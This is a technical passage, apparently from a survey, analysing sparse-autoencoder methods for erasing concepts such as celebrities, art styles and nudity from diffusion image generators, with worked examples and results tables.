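In *Concept Acupuncturist*, suppressing "Nudity" in an image generator sometimes removed the whole person from the picture, while other prompts still produced people. The nudity feature may have absorbed part of "person", or $S$ may contain a shared "person" feature that matters more for some prompts than for others. Chanin and colleagues' second test could help distinguish these explanations. It would involve removing the "person" component from the nudity feature's direction, switching the feature off again, and checking whether the person returns.

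However, when Tian and colleagues erased Adam Driver, a person remained in the painting, so absorption was at least not complete in that case.

Lei and Yao also show examples of horses and motorcycles turning into people, which are harder to interpret. They connect these substitutions to shared feature directions, but the animal-body feature is a poor explanation because it is specific to four-legged animals, which people and motorcycles are not. People ride both horses and motorcycles, so the generator may have learned to associate them with riders. Lei and Yao don't report how often the substitutions occur, and their dictionary leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, so some of what links these concepts may lie outside the features.

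### Larger dictionaries

A larger dictionary would reduce the need for concepts to share features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) find that when an SAE has fewer features than the data has underlying components, it merges correlated components, and that the merging gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. They call this hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction loss. For example, if "man" and "suit" often occur together, a narrow SAE may mix part of each concept into the other's feature.

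In the first-letter experiments, by contrast, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs. A larger dictionary has room for more specific features, each of which can take over part of a general direction. Moving to a larger SAE may therefore replace features that visibly mix two concepts with features that only appear specific.

Changing the number of active features involves a similar trade-off. When few features were active, the first-letter features rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many correct tokens, and increasing the number reduced the misses but caused more wrong firings. In erasure, a miss leaves the target concept in place, while a wrong firing damages neighbouring concepts. No SAE in these tests matched a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

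Geometry also limits how well ReLU features can separate a concept from its neighbours. A ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several fire together is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its points. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that if a neighbour's vector lies between two of the target's vectors, no number of features can cover the whole target and exclude that neighbour. The proof does not directly apply to TopK SAEs, where competition between features can produce non-convex regions.

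### Hierarchical designs

Some newer SAEs are designed to represent general and specific concepts at separate levels. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested portions of its dictionary, each of which has to reconstruct the input by itself. The smallest portion may have no feature for "short", so its "starts with S" feature has to fire on that word. This removes much of the incentive for absorption.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each specific feature has a parent, and its activation counts only if the parent also fires. The loss trains the upper levels to reconstruct the input alone and then together with each level below. During training, the method moves features that have stopped firing to parents that need more children.

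In a comparison on GPT-2 small, an older language model, with about 24,000 features per SAE, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs both had less splitting and absorption than a TopK SAE. But the Tree SAE had many more dead features than the other designs, and some of its parent-child pairs were still unrelated in meaning.

Features can fire together without being related. In one example from Cao and colleagues, a feature for times and days, such as "today" and "morning", always fired when a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" did. It fired only weakly on the political words, and the two features had no meaningful connection. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the directions of both features to match the specific concept.

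Concepts still overlap even in a successful hierarchy, because it puts "man" back into a general feature that fires for Clinton and for other men. Naive deactivation would switch that feature off, which could harm neighbours more than it would with absorption. More selective methods benefit because they can leave "man" on and remove a Clinton feature that contains less of it.

Learning a general feature can also prevent an SAE from learning specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues argue that if a Matryoshka SAE already has the common direction, it will add a fruit's specific feature only when $\lambda < \alpha^2$. For two fruits, the threshold for an ordinary SAE is $2\alpha^2$. When $\lambda$ is between these values, the Matryoshka SAE would represent "fruit" but not the difference between an apple and a pear, so there would be no specific feature to switch off. The argument assumes that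 the first level learns exactly the common direction.

Cao and colleagues' main experiments measure reconstruction, interpretability and the quality of the hierarchy, but not erasure. It is therefore unknown whether less absorption on a GPT-2 spelling task means that an image generator could erase Clinton and still show a generic man in the picture.

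## Removing only the features that no neighbour uses

If the SAE has learned a clean "man" feature, the obvious way to protect other men when erasing one man is to leave that feature on. Tian and colleagues' method, Interpret then Deactivate (ItD), applies this idea by switching off only the target's features that no concept in a retain set uses. ItD also has a gate that leaves most prompts unedited, and the gate may explain much of the method's published success.

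### From a name to a list of features

ItD selects features in four steps:

1. Pass the target's name through the text encoder and the SAE, which gives a set of activations for each token. For each feature, take the highest activation across the tokens.
2. Keep the $K_{\text{sel}}$ features with the highest values. For a concept $C$, call this list $F_C$.
3. Make the same kind of list for every concept $R$ in the retain set $\mathcal{R}$, and delete from the target's list every feature that appears on any of them:

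$$S_C = F_C \setminus \bigcup_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F_R$$

4. If there are several targets, combine what is left of their lists into one set $S$.

The encoding, scaling and decoding then work as before.

Taking the highest activation across a name's tokens works well because the identity may become clear only at the last token. If Clinton's identity feature has an activation of 0 on "Bill" and 4 on "Clinton", the maximum is 4, while the average is 2.

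Step 3 compares each target only with the retain set, not with the other targets. Bill Clinton and Hillary Clinton are both among the 50 celebrities that Tian and colleagues erase, so a feature that only those two share correctly stays in $S$. Adding a target later requires repeating the steps but no training. If the new target was in the retain set, it has to come out of that set first, and the lists for the earlier targets need recomputing because its features no longer need protection.

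Some pairs in this experiment are hard to separate, such as Jake Gyllenhaal, who is a target, and his sister Maggie, who is one of the celebrities to preserve. If a feature for their surname ranks high for both, step 3 deletes it from his list, and the erasure has to rely on features for "Jake" or for the full name. The face classifier recognised none of the 50 targets after the erasure, so enough other features must have remained after step 3.

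The rule protects only the features that rank in the top $K_{\text{sel}}$ for a concept in the retain set. A feature can activate for a retained concept, miss that concept's top $K_{\text{sel}}$, and remain in $S$. Tian and colleagues write that normal concepts do not activate the selected features, so the edit does not influence those concepts, but the rule does not guarantee this.

This is most likely to happen with long captions. The SAE allows 64 active features per token, so a caption of ten tokens can activate up to 640. If $K_{\text{sel}}$ were 64, the caption's list would contain only a tenth of those 640, and "man" might be missing even though the caption mentions a man. Tian and colleagues don't give the value of $K_{\text{sel}}$, so it is hard to tell how often this matters.

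### How the gate recognises a target

The gate measures the SAE's reconstruction error after the edit. This is why an error above the threshold $\theta$ can reveal a celebrity's name, even though the SAE learned from both target and preserved celebrities. Tian and colleagues don't make this timing explicit in their notation, but the gate's accuracy in their experiments depends on the multiplier, which could not happen if they measured the error before the edit.

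If $\hat{x}'$ is the decoded vector after the edit, the error is

$$x - \hat{x}' = r + (1-m)\sum_{i \in S} z_i f_i$$

where $r$ is the SAE's ordinary reconstruction error. If no feature in $S$ fires, only $r$ remains. If some do, and the vectors involved are roughly orthogonal, the squared error is approximately

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}'\rVert^2 \approx \lVert r\rVert^2 + (1-m)^2 \sum_{i \in S} z_i^2$$

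Suppose that $\lVert r\rVert^2$ varies between 5 and 30 across prompts, that $S$ contains only Clinton's identity feature, and that this feature has an activation of 4.

| Multiplier | Squared error without the target | Squared error for Clinton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 30 | 21 to 46 |
| −1 | 5 to 30 | 69 to 94 |
| −2 | 5 to 30 | 149 to 174 |
| −4 | 5 to 30 | 405 to 430 |

At a multiplier of 0, the ranges overlap, so any threshold either misses some prompts about Clinton or catches some harmless ones. At −2, a threshold of 100 separates the two groups of prompts.

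With a gate, a negative multiplier can therefore help neighbours instead of harming them more. A neighbour for which the feature fires at 1 has a squared error between 14 and 39 at a multiplier of −2, so its original vector passes through unchanged. This benefit is limited, because once the edit's contribution is much larger than $\lVert r\rVert^2$, a stronger multiplier raises the error of targets and neighbours in the same proportion. The gate then compares how strongly $S$ fires for each of them, and a neighbour that uses those features as much as the target does will be edited at any multiplier.

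The ablation fits this account. Tian and colleagues varied the multiplier from −8 to 0 and set the threshold each time so that the gate missed no target. Below −1, the gate identified other celebrities, artists' styles and COCO captions well. Below −2, it also let through more than 95% of the prompts in DiffusionDB-10K, a sample of 10,000 prompts that users wrote for Stable Diffusion.

Tian and colleagues define the gate for "a text embedding", which could mean one token's vector or the whole prompt, and they report its accuracy per prompt. The difference matters when a prompt mentions both the target and a neighbour, as in "Bill Clinton beside a bearded man". A gate applied token by token could leave some of the later words unchanged. A gate applied to the whole prompt would replace every token's vector with its decoded version, which would also discard whatever the autoencoder failed to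 reconstruct.

### Results for celebrities and artists

For the main experiment, on Stable Diffusion v1.4, Tian and colleagues trained the SAE on 57,000 texts: 200 celebrities' names in 100 sentence templates each, 200 artists' names in 35 templates each, and 30,000 COCO captions. They then erased 50 celebrities at once. The retain set contained 100 other celebrities and 1,000 of the COCO captions.

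Tian and colleagues generated 25 images of each celebrity from five templates, such as "A sketch of" followed by the name, with five random seeds each. The table compares ItD with four earlier methods. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers. AdvUnlearn, as they used it, fine-tunes the text encoder against prompts designed to bring the target back. MACE and CPE add a small module to the cross-attention layers for each target.

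| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Preserved celebrities recognised | FID on DiffusionDB prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 7.30% | 10.39% | 9.46 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.00% | 2.84% | 63.61 |
| MACE | 3.29% | 84.64% | 11.10 |
| CPE | 0.37% | 88.26% | 4.18 |
| ItD | 0.00% | 89.12% | 0.91 |

AdvUnlearn matched ItD's 0% on the target celebrities, but it also erased almost all the others. ItD kept the others at 89.12%, exactly the same as the unedited model. Their CLIP score was also identical, at 34.87, and the KID between the edited and unedited models' images was 0. These matches suggest that the gate left these prompts unchanged and the generator produced the same images as before.

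When Tian and colleagues erased 100 artists' styles with the same SAE, the FID on DiffusionDB prompts was 1.07, against 5.72 for CPE.

The results on preserved celebrities are weaker evidence than they look, because the same 100 people were in the SAE's training data, the retain set and the test. The COCO captions have the same problem, since all of them were in the training data and 1,000 were in the retain set. Celebrity erasure was also tested on 100 artists' styles that were not in the retain set, but these styles are not near neighbours of the erased celebrities.

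DiffusionDB is the fairest of the checks because its prompts appeared in neither the training data nor the retain set, but its FID mostly measures how often the gate let prompts through unedited. If that happened for about 95% of the prompts, the unedited model made about 9,500 of the 10,000 pictures, and a low score was almost certain however bad the other 500 were. Some of those 500 prompts may also have named a target, in which case the change was intended.

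Most DiffusionDB prompts are also not about neighbours. One of the prompts that Tian and colleagues illustrate has Bernie Sanders meeting Eugene Debs, two politicians on neither the erase list nor the preserve list, but there is no separate score for such people. The SAE's training data covered 200 celebrities, and the experiment used 150 of them as targets or preserved concepts. A better test could have used the other 50 as neighbours outside the retain set.

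### Results for nudity

For nudity, Tian and colleagues trained a second SAE on the COCO captions and 10,000 DiffusionDB prompts with a high score for explicit content. They collected the target's features from the words "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found 18 exposed body parts after erasure, compared with 743 for the unedited model and 40 for CPE.

Ten of the remaining 18 detections were of male genitalia, compared with seven before the edit. ItD may have missed features specific to male nudity, or some of the detections may be false positives. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which edits activations without an SAE, reports a similar pattern. Total detections fell from 612 to 13, but those of male genitalia fell only from seven to five. The counts are too small to decide between the two explanations.

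Retention was worse than in the celebrity experiment. The CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.02 to 30.42, whereas erasing 50 celebrities had not changed it. CPE scored 31.19, and ESD-x, which left 315 nudity detections, scored 30.69. ItD removed more nudity than either, but its images matched ordinary captions less well. Nudity is also the target in Tian and colleagues' own example of shared features.

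The fall also gives a rough idea of how often the gate opened. If it had opened for only 5% of the captions, those captions would have had to lose 12 points on average, more than the 9.84 that artists' styles lost when they were the target. The gate therefore probably opened for a larger share, if Tian and colleagues used it here in the same way. They may instead have run this test without the gate, in which case the loss would include the reconstruction error on every caption. They don't report how often the gate opened, or separate scores for captions with and without people.

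Nudity is hard to erase with a gate that depends on the prompt, because many I2P prompts lead to explicit images without naming anything explicit. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, SPM, which acts only when the prompt resembles the target, reduced nudity detections from 612 to 608. A gate sensitive enough to catch such prompts is also more likely to act on harmless prompts about people.

The gate can also miss a prompt that evokes the target without activating the features in $S$, and so leave it unedited. Tian and colleagues tested this with UnlearnDiff, a tool that searches for prompts that bring erased content back. It succeeded in 12.61% of cases against ItD, 21.13% against AdvUnlearn and 66.90% against MACE.

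### Subtraction or gate?

In their appendix, Tian and colleagues vary the multiplier, the layer and the dictionary size, but they don't test the method without the gate or without the subtraction, so the results cannot show how much either contributes. Separating their effects would require testing the method with both parts, with each alone and with neither, and scoring all four versions on neighbours outside the retain set.

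Subtraction may help mainly by making the gate accurate. In the constructed example, the squared activations of Clinton's four features add up to 30 for him and 13 for the bearded man, so naive deactivation at a multiplier of −2 adds 270 to Clinton's squared error and 117 to the bearded man's. A threshold can still separate these two values, but with 50 targets and thousands of prompts, the ranges for targets and neighbours would soon overlap. After subtraction, the identity feature adds 144 for Clinton and nothing for the bearded man.

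Experiments in the denoising network support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues examined a gate that measures how far each image patch's activation points in the target's direction, without any information about neighbours. At the default threshold, the gate fired on 65% of the activations from retained concepts and missed 21% of those from the target. Raising the threshold reduced the false alarms but made the gate miss more of the target's activations.

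In the text encoder, by contrast, a target may be easy to detect even without an SAE. *TEA* (2026) trained linear classifiers to tell prompts about a concept from prompts about its intended replacement, and the classifiers could do this at every layer of Stable Diffusion v1.4's original encoder. Tian and colleagues found that their gate was close to 100% accurate on the other celebrities, styles and COCO captions whichever layer they chose. So an accurate gate is only weak evidence that the features in $S$ are specific enough to edit without a gate.

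Tian and colleagues' comparison of SAEs with $2^{15}$ to $2^{19}$ features is more informative about sharing. In the smaller SAEs, each feature fired on more tokens, and the gate separated targets from other concepts less well. A feature that fires often is more likely to appear on some retained concept's list, so a small dictionary also leaves fewer features to erase after subtraction.

### How large the retain set should be

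If the retain set is too narrow, shared features stay in $S$. In the constructed example, comparing Clinton only with a landscape would remove nothing from his list, and ItD would amount to naive deactivation with a gate. Adding the bearded man to the retain set removes "man" and "face" from the list.

Every addition can only shorten the list, so a set that is too broad may leave nothing to switch off. Suppose each of $N$ retained items uses a given feature with probability $p$, independently of the others. The feature survives subtraction with probability

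$$(1-p)^N$$

For the 1,100 items in Tian and colleagues' retain set, this gives about a third if $p$ is 0.001, but almost zero if $p$ is 0.01.

| Probability that one item uses the feature | 100 items | 1,100 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 33% | 0.005% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.002% | practically 0 |

Real retain sets remove fewer features than sets of independent items would. A hundred celebrities will mostly remove the same features for faces and people. The average feature is also rare. If each item's list had 64 entries, an average feature in a dictionary of 524,288 would have a probability of about 0.0001 of being on any one list. Subtraction works because some features are used much more than others. The feature for "man" is on many lists and is removed early, while a feature for one person's identity may not be on any of them.

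The rule causes problems for features in between. If a feature fires strongly for the target but is on the list of just one of the 1,100 items, ItD discards it, just as it discards "man". That single appearance might come from an unusual caption or an accidental overlap between directions. ItD can therefore discard the target's most useful feature without any warning.

A simple remedy would be to let a feature stay in $S$ even if a few retained items use it. With a limit of two items, the share of features that stay in $S$ at $p = 0.001$ would rise from 33% to 90%. At $p = 0.01$ it would still be only 0.12%, so common features would remain protected. However, the one or two retained items that use a removed feature may lose something they need. Tian and colleagues don't test such a tolerance. Cywiński and Deja avoid the problem by ranking features by how much higher their average activation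 is for the target than for other concepts.

### Which neighbours to include

Tian and colleagues took their retained concepts from the lists that earlier methods used during fine-tuning, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't mean that those lists suit an SAE. A better starting point is to ask which concepts an erasure usually damages. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tested five methods that edit weights or add modules, on four kinds of relation:

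- **Similar appearance:** cats and tigers.
- **Similar artistic style:** Van Gogh and Cézanne.
- **Members of one larger category:** goldfish and koi.
- **Habitual pairs:** the sun and the moon.

The damage was often large. With MACE, the share of similar-looking objects that a classifier recognised fell from 85.0% to 66.4%, and the share for similar artists fell from 69.0% to 49.2%. With Receler, another method, recognition of related members of a category fell from 92.1% to 36.7%. These figures don't carry over to SAEs, but the four relations are useful for listing neighbours. The last relation would be easy to miss in a search for similar pictures alone.

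Amara and colleagues used language models and the ImageNet category tree to find related concepts, then had people check that the generator could draw each one. This check is worth copying because protecting a neighbour that the unedited model can't draw has no benefit, but still removes its features from the target's list. Synonyms of the target, such as "kitten" when the target is "cat", must also stay out of the retain set, since subtracting their features would remove the ones that the erasure needs.

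Some evidence supports concentrating on close neighbours. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) replaced an erased concept with seven alternatives, from a synonym to an empty prompt, and found each time that the damage was confined to a few other concepts. Two exceptions, "Bell Cote" and "Oboe", were damaged whichever concept was erased. A list based on similarity would miss fragile concepts like these, which is a reason to add a sample of ordinary captions.

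*SELECT* (2025) automates the search for close neighbours. It looks for "siblings" of the target, which are close but distinct concepts, and adds the highest-ranked ones to the retain list of an existing erasure method.

*SPEED* (2025) instead calculates how far an unprotected erasure would shift each retained concept, and protects only those that would shift by more than the average. It edits the model's weights, and each protected concept restricts the possible edits, so protecting unaffected concepts is wasteful. With ItD, including a retained concept that shares no features with the target is harmless because it removes nothing from the list.

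The same filter could still help an SAE. One could apply naive deactivation to each candidate for the retain set, calculate how much of its vector is lost, and drop the candidates that lose very little. A weak or accidental overlap would then not prevent the erasure from removing an important feature. This needs only the encoder and the SAE, with no image generation, though the size of the loss is an imperfect guide to how much the picture changes.

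For nudity, it is hard to decide what counts as a neighbour. Captions about swimmers or sunbathers would protect ordinary beach pictures, but they may also activate features for bare skin that the erasure needs to switch off. The choice is harder still if the aim is to erase naked men and keep naked women. Tian and colleagues don't say which retain set they used for nudity, so readers can't tell from their results which concepts they treated as neighbours.

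### When too little remains to erase

Even a well-chosen retain set can protect so much that the target stays recognisable. The clearest demonstration comes from methods that use directions instead of features. Wu and colleagues represent each concept by the average difference in activation between matched prompts with and without it. To protect neighbours, they remove the part of the target's direction that lies in the span of the retained concepts' directions. This is the counterpart of ItD's subtraction.

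Completely removing the part of the direction shared with neighbours protected the retained concepts, but Snoopy was still recognisable when he was the target. When the target was Sonic, the original direction, which included the shared part, turned Snoopy, now a neighbour, into an ordinary dog.

Complete removal also allows more concepts to be retained when it subtracts features than when it erases directions. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) makes the directions to erase orthogonal to every retained one, which leaves anything in the retained space unchanged. But Stable Diffusion v1.4's text encoder uses vectors of 768 numbers, so 768 independent retained concepts would leave no direction to erase. An SAE with 524,288 features has no such fixed limit.

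Wu and colleagues' solution is to remove only some of the shared part. They measure the overlap $o$, the fraction of the target direction's squared length that lies in the retained space, and remove a fraction $1-o$ of the shared component. After they rescale the direction to length 1, the fraction still in the retained space is

$$\frac{o^3}{1 - o + o^3}$$

An overlap of 25% falls to 2%, so neighbours that share little with the target are almost fully protected. An overlap of 80% falls only to 72%. The method therefore gives up most of the protection for the neighbours that are hardest to separate from the target, to keep the erasure effective. In an ablation, erasure collapsed without this adjustment.

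ItD has no such intermediate option, because a feature is either in $S$ or not, and every feature in $S$ gets the same multiplier. *PEAK* (2026) fine-tunes the generator's weights to suppress the target's features while limiting how much the other features change, so a non-target feature can change slightly if erasing the target requires it. The drawback is that this method no longer leaves the original weights unchanged.

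## Ranking features by how much more the target uses them

ItD drops a feature from $S$ as soon as one retained concept uses it. Cywiński and Deja's method, SAeUron, measures how much more the target uses each feature than other concepts do, and edits the features with the largest difference. An important feature can stay in $S$ even if a stray caption also activates it. The weakness is that SAeUron averages over the other concepts, which can hide one badly affected neighbour.

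### SAeUron's score

To score the features for a concept $C$, Cywiński and Deja run prompts with the concept (the data $D_C$) and without it ($D_{\neg C}$) through the generator. They record each feature's average activation $\mu_i$ at every denoising step $t$. The score is

$$\text{score}_i(t) = \frac{\mu_i(t, D_C)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t, D_C)} - \frac{\mu_i(t, D_{\neg C})}{\sum_j \mu_j(t, D_{\neg C})}$$

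with a tiny constant in each denominator to prevent division by zero. The first fraction is the feature's share of all activation on the target data, and the second is its share on the other data. A feature that fires equally for everything scores zero, as does one that never fires. Most features score close to zero.

Each denoising step has its own ranking, so $S$ can change while the image forms. The scores come from 80 prompts per object, or 20 per style, over 100 steps.

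Before ranking, Cywiński and Deja discard dead features and those above the 99th percentile for how often they fire. They then add the features whose score passes the cut-off $q$ to $S$. In one version of the paper, $q$ is a percentile of the scores, and the 99.999th percentile selects a single feature per step from their dictionary of 20,480. A later version takes a fixed number of top features instead.

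The edit has a condition of its own. At each image position, a feature in $S$ changes only if it fires above its average over the whole dataset $D$, target and other images together:

$$z_i \;\to\; \gamma\,\mu_i(t, D_C)\, z_i \quad \text{if } z_i > \mu_i(t, D)$$

The multiplier $m$ is the negative constant $\gamma$ times the feature's average on the target, so the features that the target uses most get the strongest reversal.

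One feature per step is enough for styles, but the number needed for objects varies a lot. Cywiński and Deja use one feature for cats, two for dogs, 25 for horses and for humans, and 30 for trees and for waterfalls, with $\gamma$ between −5 and −30. They tuned the number of features and $\gamma$ separately for each object. In their tests on cats, dogs and towers, a broad range of values worked about equally well, but the *SAEmnesia* presentation says the number of features needs careful tuning.

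Two checks suggest that the score finds the right features. When Cywiński and Deja gave the generator an empty prompt and amplified the top features for a style, the pictures took on that style. A simple classifier could also identify the object in a picture at most of the denoising steps, using just two top features per object. However, the classifier also did clearly better than chance with two random features per object. Many features outside $S$ evidently carry traces of each object, and these features stay active after the erasure.

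### Results on UnlearnCanvas

The table compares SAeUron, when it erases one concept at a time, with two methods that fine-tune the generator's weights. One of these, SalUn, changes only the weights that matter most for the target.

| Score | SAeUron | SalUn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style: erasure accuracy | 95.80% | 86.26% | 98.58% |
| Style: retention of other styles | 99.10% | 90.39% | 80.97% |
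| Style: retention of objects | 99.40% | 95.08% | 93.96% |
| Object: erasure accuracy | 78.82% | 86.91% | 92.15% |
| Object: retention of other objects | 95.47% | 96.35% | 55.78% |
| Object: retention of styles | 95.58% | 99.59% | 44.23% |

SAeUron's results for styles are excellent. For objects, it protects neighbours far better than ESD but erases less, and SalUn beats it on all three scores. Humans were among the hardest objects to remove.

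The 95.47% average for other objects is also consistent with serious damage to individual neighbours. With 20 objects, there are 380 pairs of an erased object and one that should survive. If erasing dogs destroyed every picture of a cat and did nothing else, the average would fall by only about 0.26 percentage points. The actual shortfall of 4.53 points is equivalent to losing about 17 pairs completely, though some of it may come from pictures the unedited model also gets wrong.

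#### Styles the SAE never saw

Cywiński and Deja also trained an SAE on 25 of the 50 styles and used it to erase all of them.

| Target style | Erasure accuracy | Retention of other styles | Retention of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the SAE's training data | 99.76% | 99.23% | 98.48% |
| Not in the training data | 51.00% | 67.38% | 98.36% |

They present the 51% as evidence that SAEs generalise, which is fair, since the SAE had no examples of these styles. The drop in retention from 99.23% to 67.38% is more relevant to the effect on neighbours. Retention probably fell because the SAE had no feature specific to an unseen style, so the top-ranked feature was one that other styles depend on.

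A relative cut-off makes this failure easy to miss because the top feature always passes, whether it scores 0.39 or 0.02. A minimum score would at least warn that the dictionary has no suitable feature.

#### Concepts without a fixed appearance

SAeUron hardly works on abstract concepts. Cywiński and Deja used it to try to remove six kinds of inappropriate content from images generated with the I2P prompts. The share of images that the Q16 classifier flagged as inappropriate fell only from 46.9% to 44.6%, and for hate and harassment it rose slightly. They think this is because features inside the denoising network represent visible things, such as a cat's ears or whiskers, and hate has no such parts.

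After the edit, none of 143 prompts that normally produce nudity did so, and an attack that rewrote the prompts succeeded on only two (1.4%).

### How the average hides a neighbour

Suppose the activations on the target's data add up to 10, with 4 from the identity feature and 5 from the "face" feature. On the other data, the activations also add up to 10 on average, with 0.1 from the identity feature. The identity feature then scores $4/10 - 0.1/10 = 0.39$.

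The score for "face" depends on how many of the 20 other concepts use it. Each concept that does has an activation of 4.

| Other concepts that use "face" | Average on the other data | Score of "face" | Rank against identity (0.39) | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | first | stays in $S$ |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.48 | first | removed |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.40 | first | removed |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.38 | second | removed |
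| 20 | 4.0 | 0.10 | second | removed |

The score works as intended if all 20 neighbours use "face", but if only one does, "face" ranks first. If the cut-off then selects only one feature, the edit would reverse that neighbour's "face" feature and leave the target's identity feature on.

SAeUron's other safeguards don't help a neighbour that shares a feature only with the target, because they protect features that many concepts share. A feature that fires for two concepts out of 21 is too rare for the filter on common features. The above-average condition fails too. With equal amounts of data for each concept, the overall average of "face" is about 4.05 if every concept uses it, so a neighbour with an activation of 4 falls just below the threshold and isn't edited. If only one neighbour uses it, the average is 0.43, and that neighbour's activation of 4 is far above the threshold.

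This seems to have happened with cats and dogs. For the first 10 of the 100 denoising steps, Cywiński and Deja's ranking selects feature 17704, which is involved in drawing the animals' heads, for both. When cats are the target, dogs are only one of 19 other objects, so their use of the feature barely raises the average. Erasing either animal made pictures of the other worse, especially pictures of cats when dogs were erased.

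At later steps, the features selected for one animal fire weakly or not at all on the other. One could therefore drop feature 17704 during those first ten steps, but a diffusion model determines much of the layout early, so the target's head might still appear in the image. Cywiński and Deja don't test this.

#### Using the worst neighbour instead of the average

Subtraction removes "face" here, but it can also remove the identity feature. The identity feature's average of 0.1 over 20 concepts might come from one concept, perhaps a brother with the same surname, that activates it at 2. If the feature is on the brother's list, subtraction leaves no features to switch off in this example.

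A score could avoid both failures by comparing the target with whichever neighbour uses the feature most:

$$\text{share on the target} - \max_{R}\,(\text{share on neighbour } R)$$

"Face" now scores $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$ even if only one neighbour uses it. The identity feature scores $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$ even though the brother also uses it, so it ranks first. This score is noisier, because a maximum over many neighbours can depend on a few unusual prompts. Cywiński and Deja use only the average, so this variant would need testing before use.

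### Subtracting a concept from every prompt

In the text encoder, the simplest approach is to skip the comparison with neighbours altogether. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, encode a phrase that describes the target and add its decoded features to the prompt's own vectors:

$$x' = x + \lambda \sum_i z_i(C)\, f_i$$

Here $z_i(C)$ is the feature's activation on the phrase, and a negative $\lambda$ removes the concept. For nudity, the phrase is a list of words such as "naked", "bare" and "exposed", plus the names of some body parts.

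The features to subtract come from the phrase, so the edit is the same whatever the user's prompt contains, whereas the edits described so far leave a vector unchanged if none of the features in $S$ fire. In the earlier constructed example, "Bill Clinton" had activations of 3 for "man", 2 for "face", 1 for "grey hair" and 4 for identity. At $\lambda = -0.3$, the bearded man's "man" falls from 3 to 2.1 and his "face" from 2 to 1.4. His "grey hair" also falls from 0 to −0.3, and Clinton's identity from 0 to −1.2.

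Kim and Ghadiyaram nevertheless report that nudity appeared in only 0.36% of images generated from I2P prompts, down from 17.8%. On COCO captions, the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 30.8 and FID rose from 16.71 to 18.67. Both scores worsened modestly, but COCO covers all sorts of scenes, and neither score measures the effect on specific subjects such as people in swimwear.

#### One feature for a harmful concept

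He, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Neuron Works*, use almost the same edit but filter the features first. They claim that a single feature is enough to remove a harmful concept. Their method, SNCE, finds it with pairs of prompts:

1. A language model writes 100 pairs that differ only in the target, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman".
2. For each feature, SNCE counts the token positions where it fires on the prompts with the target, and multiplies this count $F_i$ by the feature's average activation over all $N$ positions.
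3. It discards every feature that fires on any of the prompts without the target.
4. It ranks the remaining features and keeps the top one, or the top 10 or 20.

The average in step 2 includes the positions where the feature is silent, so the score can also be written as

$$\frac{F_i^2}{N} \times \text{average activation where the feature fires}$$

The score therefore counts frequency twice, so a feature that fires at 100 positions with a strength of 0.5 scores twice as high as one that fires at 50 positions with a strength of 1.

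Step 3 works like ItD's subtraction, with the matched prompts as the retain set. This works well for a quality like nudity, because a prompt with "naked" removed still mentions the woman, so the edit doesn't change the features that represent her.

The pairs are less reliable if the target is an object or a person. In one of He and colleagues' pairs for guns, the first prompt describes a photo of a gun and a cup, and the second describes only the cup. A feature for weapons in general would activate only on the first prompt, so it would count as specific to guns. A pair for knives works better because it replaces "knife" with "tool". For Bill Clinton, the matching prompt should include "a man", or the features for "man" and "face" will pass the filter.

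He and colleagues trained their SAE on the ninth block of Stable Diffusion v1.4's text encoder, with 3,072 features and $k = 32$. They counted NudeNet detections on the I2P prompts and used COCO captions to check other content.

| | Nudity detections | CLIP score | FID against the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 646 | 31.34 | – |
| SNCE, one feature | 25 | 30.97 | 15.85 |
| SNCE, 20 features | 17 | 30.87 | 16.64 |
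| DuMo, the best earlier method for erasure | 34 | 30.87 | not reported |

One feature is enough to remove most of the nudity. The count, excluding feet, bellies and armpits, falls from 304 to 7. But the SAE is small and was trained on I2P prompts and explicit DiffusionDB prompts. With so few features and so much nudity in the data, training may have combined several related concepts in one feature, which a larger dictionary could split. The test also used the I2P prompts from the SAE's training data.

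The case for a single feature is weaker for violence. SNCE reduced the share of flagged images from 40.1% to 17.7%, while ESD reduced it to 16.7% and RECE, which edits the generator's weights directly, reduced it to 14.2%. The pairs mostly differ in whether there is blood, as in "a bleeding man" and "a man", but a scene can be violent without blood.

The filter also protects neighbours less than it seems to. SNCE subtracts the selected feature at the strength it has on the target phrase, even if the feature is inactive on the user's prompt. If the feature is Clinton's identity and the strength setting is 0.8, the value He and colleagues use for nudity, the bearded man's vector moves by $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$, when its total length is only about 3.7. If SNCE instead multiplied the feature's activation on his own prompt, which is zero, his vector would not move.

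One reason to accept this drawback is that a fixed subtraction also affects I2P prompts that hint at nudity without activating the feature. It doesn't stop every such prompt, though. On P4D, a set of prompts that an automated search found to produce nudity, 42.6% still produced it with SNCE, compared with 98.7% on the unedited model.

It is unclear whether the filter protects neighbours better than subtracting all the features does. He and colleagues report nudity in 1.50% of images from I2P prompts, while Kim and Ghadiyaram report 0.36%. Both report 17.8% for the unedited model, but they report 14.0% and 2.87% respectively for ESD, so the two tests can't have been the same. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same SAE and score pictures of clothed people separately.

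### Suppressing an activation by its value

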